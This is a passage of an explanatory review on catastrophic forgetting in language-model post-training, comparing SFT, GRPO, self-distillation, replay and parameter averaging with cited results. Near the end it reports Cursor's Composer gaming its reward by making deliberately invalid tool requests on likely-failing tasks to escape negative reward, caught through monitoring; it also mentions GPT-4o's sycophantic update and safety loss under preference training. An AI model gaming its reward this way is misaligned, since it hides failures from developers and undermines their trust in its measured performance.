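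There is little direct evidence on preferences. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The models' responses became much longer, and their answers to harmful requests became more detailed. The models therefore lost some of their earlier safety behaviour under on-policy training, although this may have happened because the reward favoured longer responses.

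Chen and colleagues tested whether models kept their conversational ability after training on arithmetic puzzles. The larger Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after GRPO and 0.0% after SFT. This shows that GRPO with a checkable reward can preserve conversational ability, but it doesn't show that training on new preferences would.

Staying close to the starting policy also helps less when preferences reverse, because the policy must then move a long way, whichever algorithm trains it. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to forget as the target moved further away.

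### Replies and self-distillation in 2026

*RL Forgets!* argues that the earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining may already have covered similar material. *RL Forgets!* instead uses five recent visual reasoning tasks whose answers were harder for a 4-billion-parameter model to predict.

| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after the last task | Eleven general benchmarks |
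|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

GRPO lost nearly 11 points on the sequence, which is about half as much as SFT but still serious. The paper also disputes the idea that KL regularisation protects old tasks, and attributes that idea to Shenfeld and colleagues. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their claim concerns how close on-policy training stays to the starting model without one.

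Other work in 2026 shows that the comparison depends heavily on the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much broader forgetting when a Gemma model imitated a Qwen model than when another Qwen model did. The Qwen model trained by imitation also beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a very simple classifier, that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if training also fits their style. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found so little loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning that it did not apply its remedy there.

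Self-distillation tries to get the benefit of on-policy data without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt $s$ and a demonstration $c$, while the student sees only the prompt. The student writes a response, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. In effect, each response earns the reward

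$$r(s,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid s,c)-\log\pi(y\mid s),$$

which is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the response more likely.

On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them as the teacher. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The student learned three skills in turn while keeping the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with SFT lost each skill once training on the next began. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a capable model, since it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

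Self-distillation has its own failures. The student may write "Based on the text..." when it has seen no text, because it learns from a teacher that has. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes how such artefacts can reinforce themselves when the teacher is derived from the student. It tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which gives the teacher feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). Scores on a science test fell by 4.2 and 7.1 points after training on mathematics with two versions of SDPO.

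### Retraining, replay and averaging in practice

The best-known disclosures about repeated RLHF are now several years old. In its weekly updates in 2022, Anthropic mixed new comparisons with existing ones, which kept old preferences in the training data without any special penalty.

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes how a chat model got worse at one skill when it was fine-tuned only on recent samples of its own output. For each new version, Meta generated several answers per prompt, used a reward model to choose the best, and fine-tuned on those. Up to the third version, it used only answers from the version immediately before, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but it published no figures.

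In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model's accuracy on an earlier task fell from 100% to 5.4% after SFT on a new one, but only to 97.8% with replay. Replay also slightly improved accuracy on the new task. On independent test sets that demanded a strict response, accuracy was 3.7% without replay and only 74.0% with it, so a high score on one test of old behaviour can hide losses elsewhere.

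Replay was less effective in Lai and colleagues' test on a 3-billion-parameter model. Storing 25% of the old data reduced SFT's forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8, while GRPO's forgetting was 0.4 points with no stored data.

*Model averaging* needs no old data either. The developer mixes the parameters from before and after an update:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

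A smaller $\lambda$ keeps more of the old model and less of the new learning. Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), found that this mixture gave a better trade-off than the other methods they compared. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists WARP, which averages the parameters of several policies, among the methods behind the model's reinforcement learning.

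Averaging parameters works best when the models are close together. In the earlier example with $P(A)=\sigma(\theta_1\theta_2)$, the parameters (0.2, 5) and (5, 0.2) both give A a probability of 73%. Their average, (2.6, 2.6), gives it 99.9%, so an averaged model can behave unlike either original.

### Frequent updates from user feedback

Companies can now update deployed models far more often than the weekly schedule Anthropic used in 2022. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions to the model's output. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results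 are good.

The short cycle keeps training almost fully on-policy, because the model that Cursor updates is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the edits made by the updated Composer 1.5 and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its autocomplete model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

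These figures measure how useful the model is now, not how much it has retained. Composer's developers don't describe a replay buffer or retention penalty, so the regression tests are their main disclosed protection against forgetting. Such tests catch only the losses they are designed to detect, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

Fast feedback also exposes errors in the reward quickly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

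### Costs and failure modes

The computation figures for retraining and replay use the earlier example of ten equal batches of preferences.

| Approach | Old data needed | Computation | Privacy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything | All earlier comparisons | 55 batches' worth | Requires long-term storage of all feedback | Old preferences can outvote new ones |
| Replay | A sample | About 12 batches' worth with 5% of old data | Stores less text, but still users' text | Misses rare subjects and preserves wrong labels |
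| Penalties | None after the old task, but the old policy or a record of important parameters | Extra work on each update | Stores no old text | May miss drift on old prompts or block needed changes |
| On-policy training | None | Generating responses; 2.5 times SFT in the self-distillation experiment | Stores no old text, but live feedback brings in new user data | Forgets when the new behaviour is far from the old |
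| Model averaging | None, but the old parameters | Almost none | Stores no old text | Dilutes new learning, and mixtures can behave unexpectedly |

Replay takes far less computation than retraining, so computation is a weak reason to avoid it if a developer still has the old data. Developers can also combine replay with on-policy training, for example by mixing in stored prompts and generating fresh responses to them. Lai and colleagues tested replay only with SFT, so their comparison doesn't show how much a replay buffer would add to reinforcement learning.
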